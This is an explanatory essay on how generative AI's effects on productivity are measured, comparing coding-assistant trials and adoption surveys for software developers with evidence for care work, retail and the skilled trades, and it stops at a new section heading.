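# Where generative AI raises productivity: software work compared with care, retail and the skilled trades

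## What productivity means and how it is measured

Generative AI is software that produces new text, computer code, speech or images on request, using statistical patterns learned from very large collections of existing material. ChatGPT, the best-known example, answers questions and drafts text in ordinary language, while GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. Programmers adopted these tools early, and economists have studied the effects on their work closely. Economists know much less about the effects on non-digital occupations, meaning jobs whose main tasks are physical or done face to face, such as care aide, shop assistant or electrician.

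The name AI also covers predictive AI, which classifies things or forecasts events, and robots, which move objects, and all three often appear in the same headlines. The distinction matters most in health care. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of the evidence, describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which AI support cut the number of mammogram readings by 44%. That system classified images, so its large gain is not evidence that a program that writes text would help a nurse.

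### Output per hour and time saved

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its methods handbook, defines labour productivity as real output (output adjusted for price changes) divided by hours worked. The hours include paid travel between job sites, coffee breaks and time when a machine is down, but not paid holiday. Better routes between jobs therefore raise a plumber's productivity, just as faster repairs do. Judging a tool also requires holding quality steady, so productivity then means output of a given quality per hour worked.

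A time saving is a fall in the time that a task or job takes. It becomes a productivity gain only if the worker uses the freed time to produce more, or to produce something better. The percentage gain in output per hour then differs from the percentage of time saved. If a task takes 60 minutes, a worker can complete eight in an eight-hour day. A tool that cuts the task to 48 minutes saves 20% of the time and lets the worker complete ten, which is 25% more output per hour. If the tool instead lengthens the task by 20%, to 72 minutes, the worker completes six and two-thirds, about 17% less. In general, a tool that saves a share *s* of the time multiplies output per hour by 1/(1 − *s*), so halving the time doubles the output. Two reports of the same result can therefore give different percentages, depending on whether they state the change in time or in output. These calculations apply to one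 task, not the whole job.

Average percentage changes can mislead even when the timing is exact. If a tool turns a 10-minute task into a 15-minute one and a 100-minute task into an 80-minute one, the average change is a 15% slowdown. Yet the total time falls from 110 minutes to 95, a saving of about 14%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends comparing total times because managers pay for hours.

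Measuring only the time a worker saves can miss the time others spend fixing mistakes. Lijo imagines two analysts who have the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other thinks it looks fine and hands it over after six. On what Lijo calls the stopwatch view, the careless analyst has saved more time, but on the ledger view that analyst has passed the work to whoever finds the errors. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only when an error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix. A typo in a slide takes far less time than that to fix, but faulty wiring may take far more.

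### Why some output is easier to count

Programmers' output can be counted because professional developers keep their code in version-control software, which records each change. A developer submits a finished piece of work as a "pull request". A colleague, often a more senior one, reviews it, and if it passes, the team merges it into the product. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, used the number of pull requests as their main measure for 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. They treat a pull request as a unit of work because its scope tends to stay stable within one organisation. Its scope can differ a good deal between organisations, so pull-request counts are a poor way to compare firms.

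Even the number of pull requests is a rough measure. Only about 37% of the weekly records at Microsoft, and 13% of those at Accenture, contain any pull requests, which is one reason researchers need thousands of developers to detect an effect. The count also excludes time a developer spends helping a colleague solve a problem.

Productivity is even easier to measure in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) counted the issues that 5,172 chat agents each resolved per hour. The figure rose by 15% on average once agents had an AI assistant that suggested replies. This measure partly accounts for quality, since unresolved chats are not counted. The gain came from agents spending less time on each chat, handling more chats per hour and resolving a slightly larger share of them. The study also found a small fall in quality among the most skilled agents,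 which counting chats alone would have missed.

A care aide who cuts half-hour visits to twenty minutes raises visits per hour by 50%, from two to three, but the client may well be worse off, because unhurried company is part of what the aide provides. If an electrician's output is measured in jobs, replacing a socket counts the same as tracing an intermittent fault, and a bad repair that leads to a second call-out counts as two jobs.

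Official statisticians have the same problem. Hoskins and van Ark (2025), in *Productivity and Responsible AI in Adult Social Care*, explain that one practical method in England is to treat spending on care as the value of its output. Measured output then grows exactly as fast as inputs, so measured productivity growth is zero however well the service runs. The better method is to count activities and adjust for quality. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025), statisticians count weeks of residential and nursing care, but they have had no count of home-care hours for England since the financial year ending 2014, so they set output there equal to inputs. A tool that gave home-care workers more time with clients could affect those figures only through the quality adjustment. In the United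 States, statisticians estimate the output of government, households and non-profit bodies mainly from pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves all of them out of its business-sector series because such estimates tend to imply little or no productivity growth. Flat official productivity figures for care are therefore weak evidence that a tool has failed.

One alternative is to ask the people who receive the care. The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit, which Hoskins and van Ark use, scores eight aspects of a person's life, including safety, social contact, control over daily life and dignity. These scores come much closer to measuring what care is for, but an evaluator can seldom trace a change in them to one task, let alone to one piece of software.

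### Kinds of evidence, strongest first

Counting output is half of the work. The other half is to find out what would have happened without the tool.

In a **randomised trial**, chance decides which people or tasks get the tool. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (updated in July 2025) explains that this makes the groups alike on average, so evaluators can attribute a later difference between them to the tool. Trials of AI also have weaknesses. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run such studies, nearly all of them randomised. They described artificially narrow tasks, models that changed during a study, participants who inevitably knew they had the tool, and control groups who got access to it anyway. Microsoft ended its trial of Copilot early, in April 2023, because developers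 in the control group wanted access too. Imas adds that participants often receive training and instructions that ordinary workers never get. Results also go out of date, and rerunning a trial on a newer model is expensive.

A trial measures a tool's average effect across tasks. It usually can't show how much time the tool saved on a particular task, because each task is done only once, with the tool or without it. Lijo's re-analysis of a trial with 246 programming tasks could establish only that AI had helped on between 3% and 82% of them.

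Chance also leaves the average uncertain, and a confidence interval shows by how much. Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot raised completed pull requests by 26.08% among the developers who used it, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, here from roughly 6% to 46%. If researchers ran the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For commits, the smaller changes that developers save as they work, the estimate was 13.55% with a standard error of 10.0, so the interval runs from about −6% to 33%. The data are therefore compatible with no effect on commits and also with a large one. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so a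 study with a bad comparison or a poor measure of productivity can still produce a narrow one.

**Difference-in-differences** is a common substitute when researchers cannot randomise. If users of a tool go from 10 jobs a week to 13 while non-users go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of the tool is one extra job a week, not three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a design of this kind. The company gave its agents the assistant at different times, so agents who were still waiting served as the comparison. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That assumption fails if the workers who were already improving fastest signed up first. This is an example of selection bias, the error that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out.

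A **pre-post study** measures the same people before and after the tool arrives, with no comparison group. In the example just given, its estimate of the tool's effect would be all three jobs, including the two that came from a quieter season or a better manager. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, grades methods from 1 to 5, with 5 the most robust. Its *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Method Scale* (2016) puts difference-in-differences at 3 and pre-post studies at 2 or below.

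**Worker surveys** cover occupations that no trial has studied, and they are a good source on who uses these tools and for what. But they are a poor measure of time saved. In one trial that Imas summarises, experienced programmers believed afterwards that AI had sped them up, when it had slowed them down.

A **vendor claim** may rest on any of these methods or on none. Microsoft advertised that 67%, 70% and 75% of users of its office assistant said they were more productive after 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks. The National Advertising Division, a US advertising watchdog, concluded that the underlying study demonstrated a perception of productivity and was a poor fit for an objective claim. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported*, 2025). A company's involvement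 does not by itself discredit a study. Two Microsoft employees co-wrote the paper on the Copilot trials, for example, but the trials assigned the tool to developers at random.

This grading depends on sound data. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) once included a summary of a third study, on scientific discovery, along with those on programmers and support agents. The agency removed that summary after MIT's economics department announced that nobody should rely on the study's findings.

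### Four questions for a productivity claim

A software firm might tell a home-care agency that its note-writing tool makes carers 30% more productive. The agency should ask what output the firm counted. If it counted notes, the figure measures paperwork rather than the visits the agency provides. The agency should also ask how much of the job the tool affects. If notes take half an hour of an eight-hour shift, the tool can't free more than that half-hour. It should ask whom the firm compared the users with. If there was no comparison group, or it consisted of colleagues who had turned the tool down, some of the 30% may reflect the users' enthusiasm rather than the tool's effect. Finally, it should ask whether the saved time went into longer visits, an extra client, checking the drafts, or an easier day.

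Researchers have only begun to collect data on what workers do with the time that generative AI saves, and people who sell the tools seldom have an answer. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average. They also rated their current output, with their output before AI set at 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, or effectively zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job.

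I would not lean on the exact figure, because workers estimated both quantities themselves and careless answers drag any correlation towards zero.

The finding is still evidence against treating hours saved as output gained. Suh and Oh also found that workers who saved time tended to be more satisfied with their jobs even when their output stayed flat. A care agency that struggles to keep its staff may find that worth paying for, but it is a gain in workers' welfare, not productivity.

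## Estimating how much of a job generative AI can reach

In the home-care example, the note-writing tool could save at most the half-hour spent on notes. Every job has a similar limit, which depends on how the working day divides between tasks, so an employer can estimate it before knowing how good the tool is.

### From one task to a whole job

Suppose a job takes *T* hours, and a share *a* of those hours goes on tasks that the tool touches. Those tasks take *aT* hours and everything else takes (1 − *a*)*T*. If the tool cuts the time on the tasks it touches by a share *s*, the whole job takes

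(1 − *s*)*aT* + (1 − *a*)*T* = (1 − *as*)*T*

hours. The job's time has fallen by *a* × *s*. Output per hour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *as*), provided the worker fills the freed time with more work of the same kind.

A hypothetical developer spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing and testing code, and a generative AI tool cuts that time by 20%. A hypothetical care aide spends half an hour of an eight-hour shift on notes, and a tool cuts that time by 60%.

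| | Developer | Care aide |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time the tool touches (*a*) | 50% | 6.25% |
| Fall in time on those tasks (*s*) | 20% | 60% |
| Time saved per day (*a* × *s*) | 48 minutes (10%) | 18 minutes (3.75%) |
| Gain in output per hour | 11.1% | 3.9% |
| Time a perfect tool would save | 4 hours (50%) | 30 minutes (6.25%) |

The aide's tool is three times as effective at its task but saves well under half as much time. A perfect tool, which did its tasks instantly and without error, would have *s* = 1 and save exactly *a*. Better software can't save the aide more than 30 minutes a shift unless it also helps with other parts of the job. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one part of a program can speed up the whole.

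If a tool helps with several tasks, the total saving is the sum of the savings on each, weighted by the share of time each task takes. *s* has to be net of the time spent writing instructions and checking drafts, so it can be negative. *a* has to include time spent thinking as well as typing. For example, an electrician who asks a chatbot what a fault code means is using it for diagnosis, which may take longer than writing the invoice.

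The calculation is simple, but few employers know *a*. Researchers have tried to estimate it from job descriptions, surveys of workers, and AI companies' records.

### Exposure scores

An exposure score is a prediction, based on task descriptions, of how much of an occupation AI could affect. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper written mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It uses O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. Raters classed a task as directly exposed if ChatGPT alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, indirectly exposed if that would require additional software built around the model, and unexposed otherwise. People did one set of ratings and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, did another.

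The scores differ in how they count indirectly exposed tasks, which depend on software that someone would still have to build. The lowest score, α, leaves these tasks out and counts only the directly exposed ones. The middle score, β, gives them half weight, and the highest, ζ, gives them full weight. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, one directly exposed and four indirectly exposed, then α is 0.1, β is 0.3 and ζ is 0.5. Averaged over real occupations, the human ratings gave an α of 0.14, a β of 0.30 and a ζ of 0.46. On the β measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

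Manual jobs score lowest. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which applies β to job advertisements, scores carpenters' helpers at 0.052, short-order cooks at 0.043 and dishwashers at 0.041.

Such a score counts tasks, but the formula needs hours, so the score is not the same as *a*. If five of a job's twenty listed tasks are exposed, the score is 0.25 even if those five take only an hour a week. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that barbers came out with fairly high exposure when tasks weren't weighted by importance. They gave core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones, which helps a little. Others, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), have estimated the weights from O\*NET's data on how often workers do each task, or have asked a language model to guess the time. The threshold also distorts the score, because a task counts as unexposed even if a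 tool would cut the time it takes by 40%.

The scores also depend on the rater. The human raters knew language models well, but they did not work in most of the occupations they judged. Scores also differ between models. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three newer models the same rubric and tasks, and the average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, according to *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, an IZA World of Labor article by one of the three economists.

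Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, point out that the disagreement was largest for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, while ratings for purely physical and purely linguistic work were stable. Nursing and the electrical trade both mix mental and physical work, so claims about them are harder to judge. *AI Exposure Scores* also stresses that a list of tasks leaves out tacit knowledge, trust and relationships, which are a large part of what a good care aide provides.

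### Asking workers what they use

An exposure score estimates what a tool might do. To find out what workers do with it, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) added questions on generative AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* uses four waves of the survey, from August 2025 to May 2026, with about 5,000 people in each.

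Nobody can answer questions about thousands of tasks, so the researchers asked for each respondent's occupation and then showed the ten activities that O\*NET rates as most important for it. Respondents ticked the ones they did, 4.7 on average, and users of generative AI then ticked those for which they regularly used it. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers doing it who use generative AI for it. The denominator includes non-users, so rates are comparable between common and rare tasks.

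By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI in their jobs. Use was highest in business, finance and computing, where 78.8% of software developers and 79.7% of personal financial advisers used it. It was lowest in personal service and manual work. The share was 5.3% among animal caretakers, 10.4% among painters, 10.4% among licensed practical nurses, 11.2% among general maintenance workers and 11.3% among fast-food and counter staff.

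The task figures show the same pattern. About 61% of the people who read documents for technical information used generative AI to do so. None of those who drove trucks, took specimens from patients or inspected electrical systems for defects used it for those tasks. The rate was also zero for recording service or repair activities, which is paperwork that a text-writing program ought to be able to help with. So the physical side of a trade may not be the only reason tradespeople use these tools so little. The zeros are uncertain, though, because the table includes tasks with as few as 20 responses. If one worker in ten used the tool for a task, a sample of 20 would still contain no users about 12% of the time.

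Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than four in five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only about 15% passed 70%. No task passed 70%, and fewer than 3% reached 50%. Most developers use generative AI for something, but many still do any given task without it. An occupation's adoption rate is therefore a poor measure of *a*, because a worker who uses a chatbot for one task counts as much as one who uses it all day.

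The survey shows who does a task but not for how many hours, and it leaves out everything beyond the top ten. Respondents may also overlook AI built into software they already use, so the researchers treat their figures as a lower bound. But adoption rates by occupation in any one wave correlated at about 0.8 with those in the others, which would be unlikely if people had answered at random.

### How well the scores predict use

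Bick and colleagues later tested these predictions. In their summary, exposure scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. The best predictor was a score that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, which links the abilities a job requires to those AI systems have shown. Of the scores in *GPTs are GPTs*, ζ explained 50%, β 40% and α about 5%. A 2018 score for machine learning in general explained only 0.6%, which is below the range given in the summary. At the task level, the three *GPTs are GPTs* scores explained 7% to 44% of the variation.

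Exposure scores have a respectable record. Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings in 2023, and their ζ score accounted for half of the differences between occupations two to three years later. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, also finds that exposure strongly predicts whether a person uses generative AI, and Suh and Oh found the same pattern across occupations in Korea. The scores are cheap to produce and cover occupations with too few survey respondents to measure, so they are a sensible starting point when there is no other information about a trade.

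However, the errors are large for some groups of occupations. When Bick and colleagues fitted a line relating adoption to ζ, clerical jobs fell far below it. The line predicted that 54% of receptionists would use generative AI, but 7.6% did. The predicted and actual figures were 61% and 16.8% for medical secretaries, 52% and 18% for bank tellers, and 61% and 30% for customer service representatives. Part of the error may come from the scores. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) reports that ratings tied to evidence were lower than those of Eloundou and colleagues for data entry keyers, another clerical group.

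Workers in some manual occupations reported using generative AI at work far more than predicted. The share was about 61% among construction equipment operators, compared with a predicted 19.5%, and 73% among industrial electrical and electronics repairers, compared with a predicted 34%. These numbers are weak evidence, because an online panel may attract the operators most comfortable with software, and any list of the largest gaps will include some flukes.

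Exposure predicts individual use even less well. A worker's exact occupation explains less than 18% of the variation in who uses generative AI, and the ζ score alone explains about 8%. Bick and colleagues found that, for single tasks, the task itself explained 11% of the variation in use, while the task and the worker together explained 44%. Some people use these tools for much of their work, while coworkers with the same duties do not.

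Learning may be one reason some workers use generative AI for more tasks than others. Among current users, those who had already been using it six months earlier applied it to 0.4 more tasks. Early users may simply be keener, so a second test was based on how commonly other people use AI for the worker's other tasks, which does not depend on the worker's own choices. When that measure was ten percentage points higher, use on the task in question was about five to seven points higher. The estimate became too imprecise to rely on when the comparison was limited to people in the same detailed occupation. If learning does carry over between tasks, use in low-adoption jobs could rise without any change in the tools.

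Cost and skill also matter. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that exposure alone explained 14% of the differences in adoption between occupations in Germany. A measure that also included how productive workers are relative to their pay, and what AI costs them to use, explained almost 60%. They inferred those costs from adoption itself, which may account for some of the better fit. Still, they argue persuasively that an employer has little reason to buy a tool for a task that staff already do well and cheaply.

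### Why workers leave a capable tool unused

Bick and colleagues could not directly observe why use was low, but the tasks where adoption fell furthest below prediction suggest some reasons. Of those who prescribe treatments or devices, 4.9% used generative AI for that task, compared with a predicted 25.5%. For evaluating a patient's or client's condition, the figures were 4.2% and 17.9%. A clinician who signs a prescription is responsible for it, so a draft needs careful checking, which can use up the time the draft saves. The raters in *GPTs are GPTs* also tended to have trouble rating tasks like these, where a rule or norm calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy.

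Privacy is a likely reason for low use among medical secretaries and bank tellers, whose employers may forbid them to paste records into a public chatbot. Preparing health documents is almost entirely writing, but adoption for that task was 14.6%, compared with a predicted 27.8%.

Clerical staff also have less autonomy. A receptionist follows a set procedure in the employer's software, and someone else decides whether that software includes an AI assistant. Chief executives can try whatever tools they like, and 79.7% of them used generative AI, compared with a predicted 52.4%. Special education teachers plan many of their own lessons, and 71% of them used it, compared with a predicted 39%.

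Workers whose hands are busy, like a carer helping a client out of the bath or a roofer on a ladder, cannot type a request or read the answer. Tools that listen and speak remove part of that obstacle. Ambient scribes, for example, listen to a conversation and draft a record of it. But these tools do not do the physical work, such as lifting the client or laying the slate.

An employer can raise adoption within months by providing a privacy-compliant version of a tool or clear permission to use it. Permission won't add hours of physical work to *a*, because the tool doesn't apply to them.

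### Why chat logs give a different picture

AI companies have records of what people ask their products to do, and these cover far more activity than any survey. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), matched a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, to O\*NET's task list. *Working with AI*, by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), classified 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot. OpenAI has published similar data for ChatGPT.

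Bick and colleagues calculated the share of all generative AI use that went to each of 332 work activities, both in their survey and in data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The survey's shares had a correlation of 0.11 with OpenAI's, 0.34 with Anthropic's and 0.10 with Microsoft's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The companies' shares were also weakly correlated with one another, at between 0.08 and 0.38.

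Much of the disagreement seems to come from the software that classifies the chats, which usually has the conversation but not the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help analysing data, the work belongs under "research topics in area of expertise", the activity O\*NET lists for professors. Software working only from the request will probably file it under data analysis, which is listed for other occupations. Similarly, about 15% of ChatGPT messages were classified as editing written material, though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations where O\*NET lists that activity. Most people who edit do so as part of another task, such as preparing a report. Use is therefore concentrated in a few generic categories, and the ten largest account for between 46% and 61% of use in the companies' data, against 22% in the survey.

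The error grows when researchers convert tasks back into occupations, since a nurse who polishes a letter may then count as an editor. The user may also not be at work. Handa and colleagues note that a question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from somebody on a diet. Conversations are hard to categorize even when read in full. Tomlinson and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people sorting the same conversations reached only about 0.51, and the study's software reached 0.40 against human labels.

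In July 2026 OpenAI partly filled in the missing occupations by using the job roles that people give when they join a ChatGPT Business account. It sorted their messages into those that fit the sender's occupation, those that fit another one, and generic ones. The method covers only business accounts whose holders state a role.

A platform's users are also unrepresentative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computing occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those from businesses, but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations. Chat counts are also hard to interpret because they depend on how many people do a task, what share of them use AI for it, and how many chats each job takes. A thousand chats about wiring could come from a thousand electricians or from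 ten, and the log doesn't show how many electricians never asked.

Usage logs remain the best record of what active users do with generative AI and how well it works. In Tomlinson and colleagues' data, people used Copilot most often and most successfully to gather information, write and explain. This suggests that these are the parts of care and trade jobs worth timing.

### From one user to a whole workforce

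The estimated saving across a workforce is *a* × *s* multiplied by the share of workers who use the tool. If one in five of a care agency's aides uses the note-writing tool from the table, the saving is 3.75% × 0.2, or 0.75% of all hours. A hundred aides on eight-hour shifts would free six hours a day, which is less than one shift.

Bick and colleagues propose a similar formula, but they multiply a task's share of work and its adoption rate by the gain in output on the task, where the formula above uses the time saved. Halving the time spent on notes therefore counts as a 100% gain. For the aide whose notes take 6.25% of the shift, their formula gives a 6.25% rise in output, while the time saved is 3.1% of the shift. Their formula assumes that the aide still spends half an hour on notes and writes twice as many. The time formula suits the aide better because a home-care visit needs only one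 record. Theirs fits best where there is a backlog and every extra unit of output is useful.

Both versions need a figure for the hours, which exposure scores, task surveys and chat logs do not supply. Surveys that ask workers how many hours they saved, by industry or across the economy, avoid the multiplication but depend on workers' guesses. An agency can get a better estimate by having a few aides log their shifts for a week before it buys anything, much as researchers have timed how long nurses spend on records. The log should cover phone calls, rota changes and travel as well as notes, because the next tool may affect those instead.

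## Trials of coding assistants

A week of logged shifts shows how many hours a tool might affect, but measuring the time it saves requires a comparison with people who don't have it. Researchers have made more of these comparisons for software developers than for any other occupation. Most of their trials tested coding assistants, which suggest or write code while a developer works.

### One set task

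The first of these trials is also the most widely cited, according to *Echoes of AI* (2025), a later experiment on AI-assisted programming. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, in spring 2022, just before GitHub Copilot's general release. They randomly assigned 45 to work with Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript, a program that sends back pages on request. Each programmer was timed until the server passed twelve automatic tests, so both groups had to meet the same standard. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The control group could search the web and use programming forums as usual.

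Participants who finished the task took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a time saving of 55.8%, or 126% more output per hour. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving ran from 21% to 89%, which is equivalent to between 27% more output per hour and about nine times as much. The trial is good evidence that Copilot helped on this task, but with only 35 finishers in each group, it gives a poor estimate of how much.

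The averages leave out ten people with Copilot and 15 without it who did not complete the exercise, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are comparable. If Copilot helped some slower programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, their times raised the Copilot group's average, and the trial understates the benefit. The dropouts could also have biased the result the other way. Completion rates differed by about seven percentage points, which could be due to chance.

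After using Copilot for an hour, participants guessed on average that it had raised their productivity by 35%. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about the tool, also guessed 35% on average.

Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot. The automatic tests left them little room to influence the timings, but they did choose the task. It was a self-contained exercise, described in the instructions as a "toy", with no existing program to understand and no colleagues to consult. The task consisted entirely of writing code, whereas the hypothetical developer described earlier spends half the day on it. Even if Copilot cut the time for all of that developer's coding by 55.8%, it would save 28% of the day and raise output by 39%.

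### Three company experiments

Cui and colleagues studied Copilot in ordinary work. Mert Demirer, one of the study's economists, explains in Walsh's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that the companies designed and ran the experiments and the economists analysed the records. Each company randomised access to Copilot in a different way.

Microsoft began its trial in September 2022 and offered Copilot by email to about half of 1,746 developers. It randomised 616 of the 1,746 individually and the rest in teams of about six. Assigning whole teams makes the tool less likely to spread to colleagues in the control group. But teammates' output tends to rise and fall together, so a team of six provides less information than six unrelated people, and the standard errors have to account for this.

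In July 2023, Accenture, a consulting company, individually randomised 320 developers in Southeast Asia. It gave 61% of them access to Copilot, offered that group training and asked their managers to encourage use. The third company, an unnamed electronics manufacturer, planned to give Copilot to everyone, so it randomised when it invited each team. The invitations went out over about six weeks in autumn 2023, and the teams still waiting served as the control group.

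| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Longest time the control group waited | 8 months | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| Estimated rise in pull requests among users | 27.4% | 17.9% | 54.0% |
| Standard error (percentage points) | 12.9 | 18.7 | 42.6 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2% to 53% | −19% to 55% | −30% to 138% |
| Weight in the combined estimate | 64% | 30% | 6% |

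Only Microsoft's confidence interval excludes zero. The combined estimate of 26% weights each company by one divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise results count for more. The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but only 6% of the weight, mainly because its control group waited only a short time for access to the assistant. The total of 4,867 participants is therefore a poor guide to the precision of the result.

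### Why low take-up matters

Many developers who were offered Copilot did not use it. Two weeks after Microsoft's first email, 8.5% of those invited had signed up. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5% within two weeks, but Microsoft opened Copilot to the control group in April. The two groups therefore differed little in their use of Copilot for most of the experiment.

The simplest analysis compares all developers who were offered Copilot with all who were not. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9%, with a standard error of 3.8. This is roughly the effect a manager might expect from emailing developers the offer, since it averages those who used Copilot with the majority who ignored it.

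To estimate the effect on users, the researchers in effect divide the 3.9% rise in output by the difference in Copilot use between the two groups, which averaged about 18 percentage points over those weeks. If only 18% of the group's members accounted for the rise, their output must have grown by about 22%. This method, which economists call instrumental variables, relies on chance alone, because it never compares people who chose Copilot with people who declined it. It assumes that the email affected output only by getting people to use the tool, and the result applies only to developers whom an email can persuade.

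Dividing by a small difference in use also magnifies the uncertainty, and it raised Microsoft's standard error from 3.8 to 22.0. Halving the difference doubles the standard error, so a trial needs four times as many participants for the same precision. When the difference is 18 percentage points, a trial needs about thirty times as many developers as it would if everyone offered the tool used it and nobody else did. An employer planning a pilot will usually learn more from a small group given training and firm encouragement than from a large group that is only invited to use the tool.

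Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks in which Copilot use differed most between the groups. This raised their combined estimate of its effect from 18.7%, with an interval of −11% to 48%, to the published 26.1%. The weighting is reasonable, and it improves precision if Copilot's effect was constant over time. However, nobody registered an analysis plan before the experiments began, so readers cannot check that the researchers chose the weighting before seeing how it changed the result.

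A fourth experiment, which Accenture abandoned in 2023 after laying off 42% of the participants, gave an estimate of −39% with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21.3%. Defensible combined estimates range from about 19% to 26%.

Without using random assignment, a difference-in-differences analysis of the same data gave a gain of 7.6% at Microsoft, compared with 27.4% in the experiment, and 52.7% at Accenture, compared with 17.9%. The non-randomised estimates had much smaller standard errors, so anyone who saw only those would have been very confident in two very different answers. The experimental confidence intervals are wide enough to include both, so the data don't rule out either one.

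### Combining the trials

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) averages 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers, ten of them randomised. Some studies measured minutes per task and others counted commits or lines of code, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between the average with AI and the average without it, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary.

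The pooled effect was 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.58. If performance follows a bell curve, a typical programmer with AI would do better than about 63% of programmers without it. The effect can't be converted into a percentage of time saved without the standard deviation. On a task that takes 100 minutes on average, an effect of 0.33 would save about 10 minutes if the standard deviation is 30 minutes and about 20 if it is 60.

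Results vary widely around the average. Maier and colleagues attribute 99% of the variation to real differences between studies rather than chance. They estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.47. If those effects follow a bell curve, AI would make programmers less productive in roughly a quarter of settings.

The study setting explained about a third of the variation in effects. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and contribute to. Only the laboratory effect was clearly different from zero, but the company figure is based on three studies, too few to rule out a useful gain.

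Laboratory tasks are shorter and simpler, which may be why laboratory studies find larger effects. But Maier and colleagues rated all seven laboratory studies at high risk of bias, so weaker methods may explain part of the gap. Across all settings, studies with a lower risk of bias found an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for those with a higher risk, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

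There is some sign of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often. Without it, small studies should overestimate and underestimate the true effect about equally often. Here the less precise studies leaned strongly towards large gains, and a standard test found an asymmetry that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. A second method, which estimates how many studies are missing, found none missing.

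Maier and colleagues therefore suggest that the asymmetry reflects real differences between settings. This is plausible, because most of the small studies were done in laboratories with easy tasks. However, the second method is unreliable when results vary this much, so some disappointing trials may have gone unpublished.

The pooled effect also stayed about the same as newer studies were added, and Maier and colleagues infer that better models may not be the main source of gains. The studies are a weak test of that inference, because only two of the 14 name a model newer than GPT-3.5, the one behind the original ChatGPT.

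### Tasks beyond a worker's training

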